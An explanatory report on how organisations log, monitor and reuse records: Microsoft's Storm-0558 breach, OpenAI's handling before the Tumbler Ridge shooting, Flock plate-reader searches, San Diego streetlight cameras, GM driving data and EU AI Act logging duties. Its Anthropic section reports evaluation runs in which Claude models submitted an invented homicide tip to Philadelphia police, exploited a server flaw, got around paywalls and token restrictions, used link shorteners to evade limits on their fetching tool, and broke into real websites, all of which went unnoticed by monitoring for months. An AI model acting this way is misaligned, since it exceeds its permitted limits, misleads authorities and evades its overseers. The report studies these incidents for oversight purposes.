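Some victims also missed the warnings. A month before the FBI told Congressman Don Bacon about the attack, Microsoft emailed him a prompt to change his password. He thought the email might be a fraud, so he changed the password without using the link. Other victims told the FBI they had ignored Microsoft's messages because they thought they might be spam, and the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify.

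By the spring of 2024, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed logging, improved the monitoring of its login systems and started a company-wide security programme. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that the company had made a significant effort to improve its basic security.

The Board recommended that all cloud companies go further and give customers a free log of all access to their business data, including access by the company itself, and keep it for at least six months. It also recommended keeping logs for each signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Under that recommendation, the logs for a 2016 key that still worked in 2023 would have covered seven years.

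### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time. It had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description.

The model was in an automated test in which it made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

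Anthropic did not notice the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, 72 days after it was made, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police also had a record of the tip all along. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic called, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter probably saved detectives some work, but it also made it unlikely that anyone outside Anthropic would notice the problem.

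Anthropic's log contained enough information for the company to spot the false tip, so the delay must have come from how it checked its logs. Most likely, nobody had checked this run for this kind of mistake. The model had arguably broken none of its explicit instructions, so software that looked only for broken rules would have flagged nothing. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", and so comes close to admitting that the monitoring did not do so in July.

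The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

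Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In another case, according to Fortune, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. Any count is provisional, because Anthropic refers to the cases it has "identified to date".

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are fair, but without this information outsiders have little means of checking how much harm the models did.

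### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of everything a model read and did in a run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another that attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test incorrectly and connected them to the real internet.

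Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered the omission in August, while assembling records to share with METR, the outside evaluator. It then found a fourth break-in, from January, which had been logged for about seven months. Outsiders who ask for records can evidently help even before they read any, because the operator has to work out which records it has.

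Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the Philadelphia tip. The search covered nearly half a billion records, including many from evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. It is unclear whether the Philadelphia run was among them. Even if it was, Anthropic was looking for incidents as severe as the break-ins, and a false tip is much less severe. Even a search this large for one kind of problem can leave a company knowing little about other kinds.

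### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and injured about 25 others before dying by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

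O'Leary's letter does not state who made the final decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed part of this, telling reporters that staff had considered a referral and concluded that the conversations did not justify one, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

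After the ban, the attacker returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed it, and the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. Banning a user without telling anyone else can therefore make the danger harder to see, because the company loses track of someone it was already worried about.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

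Some of this work began several months before the letter, and so probably before the shooting. If OpenAI had relaxed its criteria by then, it might have identified the attacker by reviewing the accounts it had banned under the old ones. O'Leary does not mention such a review. OpenAI would have needed to still have the conversations, which is a reason to keep flagged records longer than ordinary ones.

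Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on. The importance of a conversation is also much easier to see after its author has killed someone. OpenAI's reviewers were looking at one account among hundreds of millions, and many people write about gun violence without planning any.

### Ten real alerts among 10,000 false ones

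Suppose an AI service handles 10 million interactions a day and one in a million is harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Real alerts: 10 harmful interactions × 99% = 9.9 a day
- False alerts: 9,999,990 harmless interactions × 0.1% = about 10,000 a day
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 10,010 = about 0.1%

Only about one in 1,000 of the detector's alerts is real, even though the detector seems excellent. This is the base-rate problem. When harm is rare enough, even a small error rate on harmless cases produces far more false alerts than real ones.

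If a person needs five minutes to read each alert, the company needs about 830 hours of reading a day, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts, including weekends. Each reviewer would read 96 alerts a shift and see a real one about once every ten shifts. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss the real one too.

Some improvements help much more than others.

| Change to the example | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
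|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Detector catches 99.99% of harmful interactions | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless ones | 9.9 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Harm is ten times as common | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A second, independent check keeps 99% of real alerts and 1% of false ones | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

The reviewers' workload depends mostly on the number of false alerts, and catching more of the harmful interactions barely changes it. A second check does not have to be very accurate to reduce that workload if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, as the calculation assumes. Two AI models might both flag the same novelist's shooting scene, in which case the second would remove fewer false alerts than the table shows.

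Reviewing logs at this scale is hard without AI. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's first stage at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Using Claude made the search possible, but the results depend on how well one Claude model recognises another's misconduct.

Another Anthropic review had a much lower alert rate than the example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company used a Claude model to search the 133 million chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, or about nine in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the chats would have produced about 133,000 false alerts. Anthropic then found that 757 of the flagged chats came from its own teams and another 378 from contractors who were testing the model's safeguards.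 Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Knowing who had written the chats removed 95% of the alerts, which no improvement to the detector could have done as easily. Unfortunately, the same information also makes a log useful for tracking people. The low number of alerts does not show how many harmful chats the model missed, and a random sample of the unflagged chats would seldom include harm this rare.

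The most reliable alarms respond to events that should never happen. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, its own systems no longer used it, so any new token signed with it had to be a forgery, and the company could identify the hackers' activity with high confidence. Google goes further and, where it can, records each token it issues in a database, so a forged token has no matching entry. Such checks can produce very few false alarms even among billions of logins.

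The State Department had the same advantage to a lesser degree, because it was monitoring one organisation's mailboxes and knew which programs normally opened them.

Conversations about violence contain few signals of this kind. OpenAI's looser criteria will probably catch more people who are planning an attack, but the police will also receive more reports about people who are not. The police then have the same problem of separating real threats from false alarms, with fewer staff, and a mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a story or having a bad night.

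### Four points of failure

Logging can fail to stop an incident in four ways, and the remedy depends on which one occurred. The log may omit the relevant event, nobody may check it, the people or software checking it may miss the problem, or those who notice the problem may not report it to anyone who could act.

| Case | Main failure | Consequence | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558: customers without the better licence | Not recorded | Commerce could not fully reconstruct the theft | Free logs by default, kept for months |
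| Storm-0558: theft of the signing key | Not recorded | Microsoft still did not know in March 2024 how it happened | A log of all access to keys |
| Claude's break-in of January 2026 | Not looked at | About seven months before Anthropic noticed | A full list of runs with possible internet access |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Not looked at | 72 days before Anthropic noticed, then nine before it told the police | A prompt check of every run on live websites |
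| Tumbler Ridge: second ChatGPT account | Not recognised | OpenAI found it only after the shooting | Better matching of banned users who return |
| Tumbler Ridge: first ChatGPT account | Not reported | Police did not hear from OpenAI until after the shooting | A different threshold, or an outside body to consult |

Some of these labels are debatable. OpenAI's reviewers were worried enough to ban the user and consider calling the police, and the dispute since then has been about the decision whether to call them. OpenAI could still argue that the reviewers did not recognise an imminent threat, so there was nothing to report. In the Philadelphia case, monitoring software may have scanned the transcript and missed the problem, which would make the case a failure of recognition.

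Fixing one failure can make the next more likely. If every Microsoft customer receives the log that the State Department used, many will have a large new file that nobody reads, and those that write alert rules for it will have to deal with false alarms. Better recording is still worthwhile because investigators can return to a neglected log later, as Anthropic did, though they can't do that for most conversations under zero data retention.

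A law that requires companies to report incidents deals mainly with failures that have already happened. It can also make the companies that search their records most thoroughly seem the least safe, as with car crash reports. Anthropic has published many incidents partly because it searched so many transcripts. Regulators could allow for this if companies also had to disclose how many of their records they searched, what they looked for and how long after each incident they did so.

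## Are records reused for other purposes? Evidence from city cameras and connected cars

Even if nobody checks records for incidents, people can still use them for purposes other than the original one. The groups that want operators to collect less predict this kind of reuse. San Diego is a good test of that prediction because the city bought cameras to study traffic and left extensive records of how police came to use them.

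### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016, San Diego's city council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current, a General Electric subsidiary, for LED lamps in about 8,600 streetlights and sensors on about 4,200 of them. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article that the local immigrant-rights group PANA republished, puts the cost at $30 million. The city's Sustainability Department pitched the project, promising better information about traffic and parking.

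The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) describes streetlight units with cameras, microphones and weather instruments. Every five minutes, each unit's software turned the recordings into anonymous code. The code described a red Subaru, for example, as a vehicle of a certain size, heading in a certain direction at a certain speed. The city published the code and kept it indefinitely. The video stayed in the streetlight for five days, until new footage overwrote it.

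In August 2018, San Diego police investigating a killing realised that a streetlight camera was at the scene and asked for the footage. They wrote rules for such requests about six months later. Police had used streetlight footage 175 times by October 2019, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Video From Smart Streetlights Goes Dark*. The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* (2023) reports that detectives had obtained footage 322 times by the time the city shut the system down in 2020, and that they called it critical or helpful in 185 instances.

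Most of the cases were serious. The City Attorney's list of the first 246 includes 44 homicides or attempted homicides and 62 fatal or serious collisions. Vandalism and illegal dumping account for 12, or about 5%. But over five days in May and June 2020, police used the footage at least 35 times in connection with Black Lives Matter protests, mostly to investigate vandalism and looting. Bowen reports in *Under Pressure From Privacy Advocates, San Diego Mayor Shuts Down Streetlight Cameras* that the cameras never produced valuable data on energy or traffic, which was their original purpose. The mayor proposed transferring them to the police and giving up on transport planning, but he soon backed down.

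The city attorney denied that the purpose had changed, since the 2016 ordinance listed "public safety" among the uses and the contract mentioned access to photos and video. Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, agree that the contract made police use likely from the start. They object that no independent watchdog raised the possibility of police use in time, while the city's project director was stressing to the press that the cameras did not currently capture video. A promise to keep to a purpose as broad as "public safety" rules out very few uses.

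San Diego owned the cameras' video but didn't have full custody of it. The mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020. According to Goodman and Paul, the city could not disable them without also turning off the lamps, and the vendor would not fix this until the city had paid what it owed.

In August 2022 the council adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. For each surveillance technology, city departments must produce an impact report, a use policy and an annual report on how they used it, according to a compliance guide by the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). The council reviews the technologies every year and can withdraw its approval. A year after adopting the ordinance, the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras with licence plate readers from Flock, this time openly for the police, according to Axios' *San Diego approves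 smart streetlight cameras* (2023).

### How a Flock search works

An officer can query Flock's network in two ways, according to HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects the access logs police release. A "lookup" takes a full plate number and returns where cameras across the state or the country recorded the plate over the past 1, 7 or 30 days. A "search" accepts part of a plate, a make of car or a bumper sticker, but covers only agencies that share footage with each other.

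Either way, the system adds an entry to its access log, and every agency whose cameras the query covered gets a copy. A small town in Virginia that joins the national network therefore receives around 150,000 entries a week, mostly about searches by other agencies. This design also made police searches on Flock unusually visible to outsiders, because anyone who obtained one town's log through a public records request could see what police were searching for nationwide.

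In December 2025, Flock removed some information from the copies of the log that other agencies receive. The table combines the log's column names with Flock's description of the change.

| Field | What it can reveal | Other agencies' copy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's name | One person's pattern of searches | Removed |
| Officer's agency | Whom to ask about the search | Kept |
| Networks and cameras covered | Whether a minor matter led to a national search | Kept |
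| Period searched | How much of a driver's past the officer saw | Kept |
| Licence plate | Repeated searches for the same driver | Removed |
| Filters, such as make or colour | Whether the officer was looking for a type of car | Removed |
| Reason | The stated purpose | Free text removed; officers now choose from a list |
| Case number | Whether a real case exists | Kept |

### What the logs revealed

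On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches for a woman's car and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered a week of data from 17,684 license plate cameras, and the second a month from 83,345 cameras, some of them in Washington and Illinois, which protect access to abortion. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* revealed the larger search later that month.

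The sheriff said his deputies were checking on the woman's welfare, and Flock called the coverage misleading. EFF then obtained a sworn statement in which the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a non-viable fetus. Deputies had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and learned that Texas law did not allow it. The partner who had reported her later faced charges over an alleged assault on her. The sergeant wrote, almost a month after the searches, that he had feared for her safety, so his motive is still open to dispute. But the sheriff's claim that she was never under investigation is very hard to believe. The log entry alone couldn't have settled this, but without it nobody would have known to ask for the detective's statement.

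Immigration searches are harder to count because local officers ran many of them for federal agents. The City of Berkeley says its police found "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies, among the terms outside agencies had used to search the city's data. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to Illinois license plate data. Flock's chief executive admitted that month in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that the company had run limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate.

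The initials do not prove that a search was about someone's immigration status. San Diego's police, for example, say they shared plate data with the border agency in cases of kidnapping and human trafficking. An outsider usually can't tell from the log which kind of search it was.

Some records were reused for more routine purposes. Police at Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 license plate searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district. EFF calculates that these made up over half of the school police's plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks across the country. The district defended the searches, saying its popularity leads to residency fraud. EFF also found searches involving job applicants, and 26 agencies that had used the system for noise complaints.

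These are small numbers in a log of millions of searches, but the true share could be much larger because officers seldom write a useful reason. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), by the public interest law firm Institute for Justice, reports on two years of searches in Norfolk, Virginia, which the firm obtained in a lawsuit. Officers entered only "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. Nobody noticed that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la".

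### Officers who tracked people they knew

The Institute for Justice lists 197 incidents involving plate readers, including wrongful stops and misuse by police. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors charged an officer accused of running more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Dozens of the incidents date from August 2026. That probably reflects closer checking more than a sudden rise in misuse, since Flock had launched a tool for spotting odd searches in April and the national press had begun covering the subject.

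Departments' own audits found many of these officers, but outsiders prompted some investigations. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry. The office concluded that he had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, although she told investigators she knew about the searches. The police department in Itasca, Illinois, fired an officer after a news organisation asked for records of misuse.

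According to a criminal complaint from early 2026, a Milwaukee driver entered a plate number on the website HaveIBeenFlocked and found that a police officer had looked it up repeatedly. Prosecutors charged the officer with misconduct.

### Why Flock removed names and plates

HaveIBeenFlocked could offer that service because at least four police departments had released their logs unredacted. By the end of 2025 the site had data on more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Flock told police customers in December that their copies of the log would no longer include officers' names, plates, vehicle details or free-text reasons. It said the change would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

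Flock had reason to remove details from the public copies of its search log. A drug dealer could look up a plate and learn that detectives were interested in it. Officers had also pasted confidential material into the log, including a full report on a fatal hit-and-run that gave the defendant's name and date of birth. But the company could have redacted only the public copies. It removed the details from the police copies too, so a town's police could no longer see who had searched their own cameras, or for whom.

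*Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) contrasts the change with the company's promises. In June 2025 Langley said that every search and its reason would be "preserved permanently" in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered. In November the company was still advertising "immutable accountability". Van Pelt runs HaveIBeenFlocked and is a fierce critic of Flock, but the quotations are from the company's own statements. The change also seemed to affect old entries. HaveIBeenFlocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* describes a reader who downloaded the same public logs at different times and found that entries had changed. A tamper-evident log would have exposed such edits without anyone comparing files by hand.

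A police department that sees a suspicious search now has to contact the other agency, quote the entry's ID number and ask for an explanation. That might catch a rogue officer whose chief is honest, but it is much less likely to work when the chief approved the search.

### The dispute over publishing the logs

Some privacy groups that want the logs to be public object to publishing the licence plates in them. EFF had unredacted logs and decided not to publish them. Its lawyer Cara Gagliano told 404 Media that its policy is "not to release data of surveillance victims", and 404 Media held back similar files for months. A log can link a plate to a word such as "homicide" or "narc", and anyone who knows a neighbour's plate could look it up and assume the neighbour is a criminal. Many of the people in the logs are innocent, and some are victims of crimes.

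Van Pelt replies that police had already released the information, that it is a fraction of what Flock shares with its customers every day, and that publicity may force legislators to act. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, Van Pelt writes that the site had an effect, since within weeks of its launch Flock was advising police to consider switching from national to statewide searches. Flock accused the site of endangering officers and tried to get its web hosts to take it down. Despite its own policy, EFF called the takedown requests "bogus" because the data came from public records.

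The Milwaukee case is the best argument for van Pelt's side, because a driver can't use a log with the plates removed to discover that an officer is stalking them. But that driver needed only the entries for one plate. A service that checked who owned a car before showing its entries would help victims just as much and expose far fewer people, although it would need exceptions for suspects in active cases. Officers' names show who used public power, and the case for hiding them is weaker once an investigation is over.

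### The August 2026 changes

In August 2026, Flock announced stricter controls on searches along with its shorter retention period. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that by 1 January every police customer must use a tool that looks for abnormal searches and locks the user out until someone reviews them. Officers must enter a code from their department's case records before a search, and the system flags emergency exceptions for review. Each customer can also choose which types of offence other agencies may search its data for, so it can refuse immigration searches.

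The detection tool seems useful. It flags behaviour such as searching for one plate under several case numbers (Kantra, 2026), and the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three deputies accused of tracking people they had relationships with. Choosing offence types is a weaker control, because an officer can lie about the offence. An ACLU blog post quoted in The Record argues that users easily got round an earlier version.

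A bigger weakness is that the controls mainly address officers who break their department's rules, but departments approved several of the known cases.

| Use of plate data | Who approved it | Likely effect of the new controls |
|---|---|---|
| Officer tracks a former partner | Nobody | A good chance of detection if the officer keeps searching |
| Texas search after an abortion | The sheriff defended it | Little, since it had a genuine case number |
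| School residency checks | The school district | Other agencies could refuse them if officers chose an honest category |
| Immigration searches | Varies | As above |
| San Diego police track one of their own officers | The police department | None, since the department considered it an authorised use |

### San Diego's second shutdown

San Diego had some of the strictest rules of any Flock customer. The San Diego Police Department (2025) told the city that sergeants audited searches every week, checking for outdated or repeated case numbers. Still, a Flock error had opened the department's data to agencies across California for about three weeks from 29 December 2023. Tamrat, in a local newspaper, reports nearly 13,000 unauthorised accesses. An internal audit found the error, but the department left it out of its first annual report and had to submit a corrected one.

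San Diego's city council voted five to three in December 2025 to keep using license plate readers. In November 2026, reporters revealed that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the department had used plate data in six internal investigations and insisted that its rules allowed this.

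On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to stop using plate readers and 5–2 to stop using the streetlight cameras. The mayor, who had defended the technology a month earlier, said "safeguards alone are not enough", according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). The city kept footage that police had already saved as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete the rest.

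The police found new uses for the data despite the ordinance. But the ordinance also gave the council a yearly vote, which let it shut the system down without waiting for a court or for the contract to expire.

### State laws

A city can't do much about a search that starts in another state, so legislators have tried to control sharing. California has restricted the sharing of plate data since before the Flock controversy. San Diego's police stopped sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, even for serious crimes, after the state's justice department contacted them in 2025. Illinois already barred the use of its plate data to investigate abortions or immigration status, so its audit could find a violation.

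Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits police use of the cameras to a short list of purposes, such as criminal investigations and missing people, and requires police to delete the data after 21 days. According to the Institute for Justice, Henrico County took away its fire marshals' access because the law prohibited them from using the system. Washington, whose cameras the Texas sergeant had searched, passed its own restrictions in 2026. California legislators cited the Texas case in support of a stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

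These laws work best when the software enforces them. Flock Safety told California agencies that it had made sharing with out-of-state and federal agencies impossible, even by mistake. It also blocks searches that contain certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare, but this stops only officers who state their reason honestly. Local promises can also conflict with Flock's contract. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, warns that the default agreement gives the company itself a licence to share plate data.

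### General Motors and the price of insurance

Unlike Flock, whose customers found new uses for its records, General Motors reused its records itself. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that a Chevrolet owner near Seattle had asked LexisNexis, a data broker, for his file after his insurance premium rose by 21%. The file listed 640 trips over six months, with their times and distances and every instance of speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration. An insurance agent told him that the file had contributed to the increase.

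The data came from OnStar Smart Driver, a feature that GM promoted as a way for drivers to improve their driving habits. In a January 2025 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process, collected drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds, and sold location and driving data without their consent. GM had already stopped the sales and closed the programme in 2024.

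The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must get drivers' clear consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let drivers obtain and delete that data. The order carried no fine and does not bind other carmakers.

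The case also suggests that mechanical data is not always harmless. Braking records alone are nearly useless for identifying someone, but once GM attached them to a named customer, insurers could use them to set that customer's premium. Someone investigating a brake fault would need the same readings but not the name.

### Police requests for robotaxi footage

Police took an early interest in robotaxis' street footage. A San Francisco police training document that Vice published in 2022 told officers that self-driving cars record continuously and could provide leads. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that detectives investigating the killing of an Uber driver in December 2021 saw Waymo cars passing in other surveillance footage, and a sergeant drafted a warrant for hours of the cars' video. In 2025 the Los Angeles police published Waymo footage of a hit-and-run in which a human driver struck a pedestrian.

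Waymo says that it generally requires a warrant or similar legal demand and that it challenges requests that are too broad. This is a much stronger barrier than Flock's, because an officer has to persuade someone outside the police. But a request for all video from an area covers everyone who was there, a problem that also arose with phone location data in Chatrie v. United States. Waymo can also volunteer its records without a legal demand, as it reportedly did in the case of the teenagers in San Mateo. These examples came to light one at a time, so they give little idea of how common such requests are.

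### How much crime does reuse solve?

Some of the cases where reuse helped are very persuasive. After the murder of a San Diego shop owner in 2018, streetlight video followed one of the masked robbers for ten blocks until he took off his mask. In another case, a driver who had run a red light blamed the other motorist for a collision that killed that motorist's wife. The footage cleared the husband. Streetlight cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was fleeing, and the video later helped convict the deputy. If the city had deleted all its video as soon as the traffic software had processed it, the evidence against the deputy would have been lost.

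The statistics are weaker. San Diego's police credited plate readers with helping in more than 390 arrests and 550 cases and with the recovery of over 410 stolen vehicles by September 2025. These are the department's own counts, and nobody knows how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. The department also noted that car theft had fallen by 20% the previous year. But the National Insurance Crime Bureau found a 17% fall nationwide in 2024, so most of San Diego's improvement probably had other causes.

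Controlled evidence is scarce. Lum and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in two neighbouring parts of Virginia, published in 2011, in which patrol cars with plate readers visited some high-crime areas and not others. They found no detectable effect on crime. However, the experiment tested whether a few mobile readers deterred offenders, not whether a large network of fixed cameras helps detectives find a suspect after a crime, which is the main benefit police claim for Flock.

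Police probably solve some serious crimes with reused records that they would not have solved otherwise, though nobody can say how many. That is a good reason to let investigators use the records, but not to let them search without a judge's permission. In the streetlight murders, detectives could have given a judge a specific crime, place and time, and an emergency exception could cover cases where a gunman is still at large. An officer who wanted to find out where an ex-girlfriend parked last night would have no crime to cite in an application.

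## Who can legally demand the records

There are several legal ways to get an operator's records besides asking a judge. European regulators will be able to send a reasoned request, a car's owner can ask for its data, and a newspaper that sues an AI company can demand any records relevant to its case. Most of these methods cover only records that someone has already kept.

### Regulators in Europe

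The main logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III), and AI that keeps regulated products such as lifts safe (Annex I). The Act distinguishes the provider, which makes a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works.
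- **Articles 19 and 26** require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period.
- **Article 21** requires providers to give a regulator access to those logs if it sends a reasoned request.
- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, falling to ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

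Providers can mostly decide what goes into the log. The law sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. According to *Article 12, EU AI Act*, a copy of the provision, these logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. An investigator could use such a log to examine a false match. It may not help with a face the system failed to recognise, because the list does not include inputs that produced no match. Companies can easily misread the rule. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, presents much the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

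None of these logging duties applies yet. Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the standards, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

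Systems already on the market when the logging rules take effect don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the rules. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. AI software changes often, so how long other systems stay exempt will depend largely on which changes regulators consider significant.

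The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which formally took effect in August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that define them, so it is hard to see how any company could violate it before December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, which the regulation did not postpone either.

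Even when Article 73 takes full effect, its reporting deadlines will start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. If a company overlooked something in its logs for weeks, as Anthropic did with the false tip to Philadelphia police, those weeks would not count toward the deadline.

Cars fall almost entirely outside these duties because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same category but required the Commission to write matching rules on logs and incident reports for AI in machines, to apply by August 2028.

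### What "under their control" leaves out

Article 21's main limit is that providers must open their logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). If a bank runs a hiring tool on its own servers, the company that made the tool may have no logs to hand over.

| Where the high-risk system runs | Who has the logs | Who must keep them | How a regulator gets them |
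|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's servers | The provider | The provider, for six months | A reasoned request under Article 21 |
| On the customer's servers | The customer | The customer, for six months | General powers over companies that use AI |
| In software the customer built on another company's model | Mostly the customer | The customer, which now counts as the provider | Article 21, addressed to the customer |
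| On a private person's computer, for personal use | That person | Nobody | No practical route |

The gap in the second row is only partial, because deployers have to cooperate with regulators, who can demand data from them under the EU's general product rules. But a regulator looking for bias in a hiring tool would first need to find out which companies had installed it.

The third row matters for customers with zero data retention. From December 2027, a bank that builds a hiring system under such terms will still need to keep its own log. But the law doesn't require that log to contain every prompt and reply, so the bank could comply and still lack the text that explains an applicant's rejection.

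A rejected applicant can't demand the log under the AI Act. The law will give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some important decisions, which is useful but relies on the deployer's account of its own system. Under the 2026 changes, an equality body can ask the AI regulator for records that companies keep under the Act, and the regulator must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Six months is still a short time for a complaint to reach an equality body and for the body to work out what to ask for.

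### The AI Office's stronger powers

The AI Office has broader powers over a smaller group of companies. It supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would usually include a leading AI developer's chatbot. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

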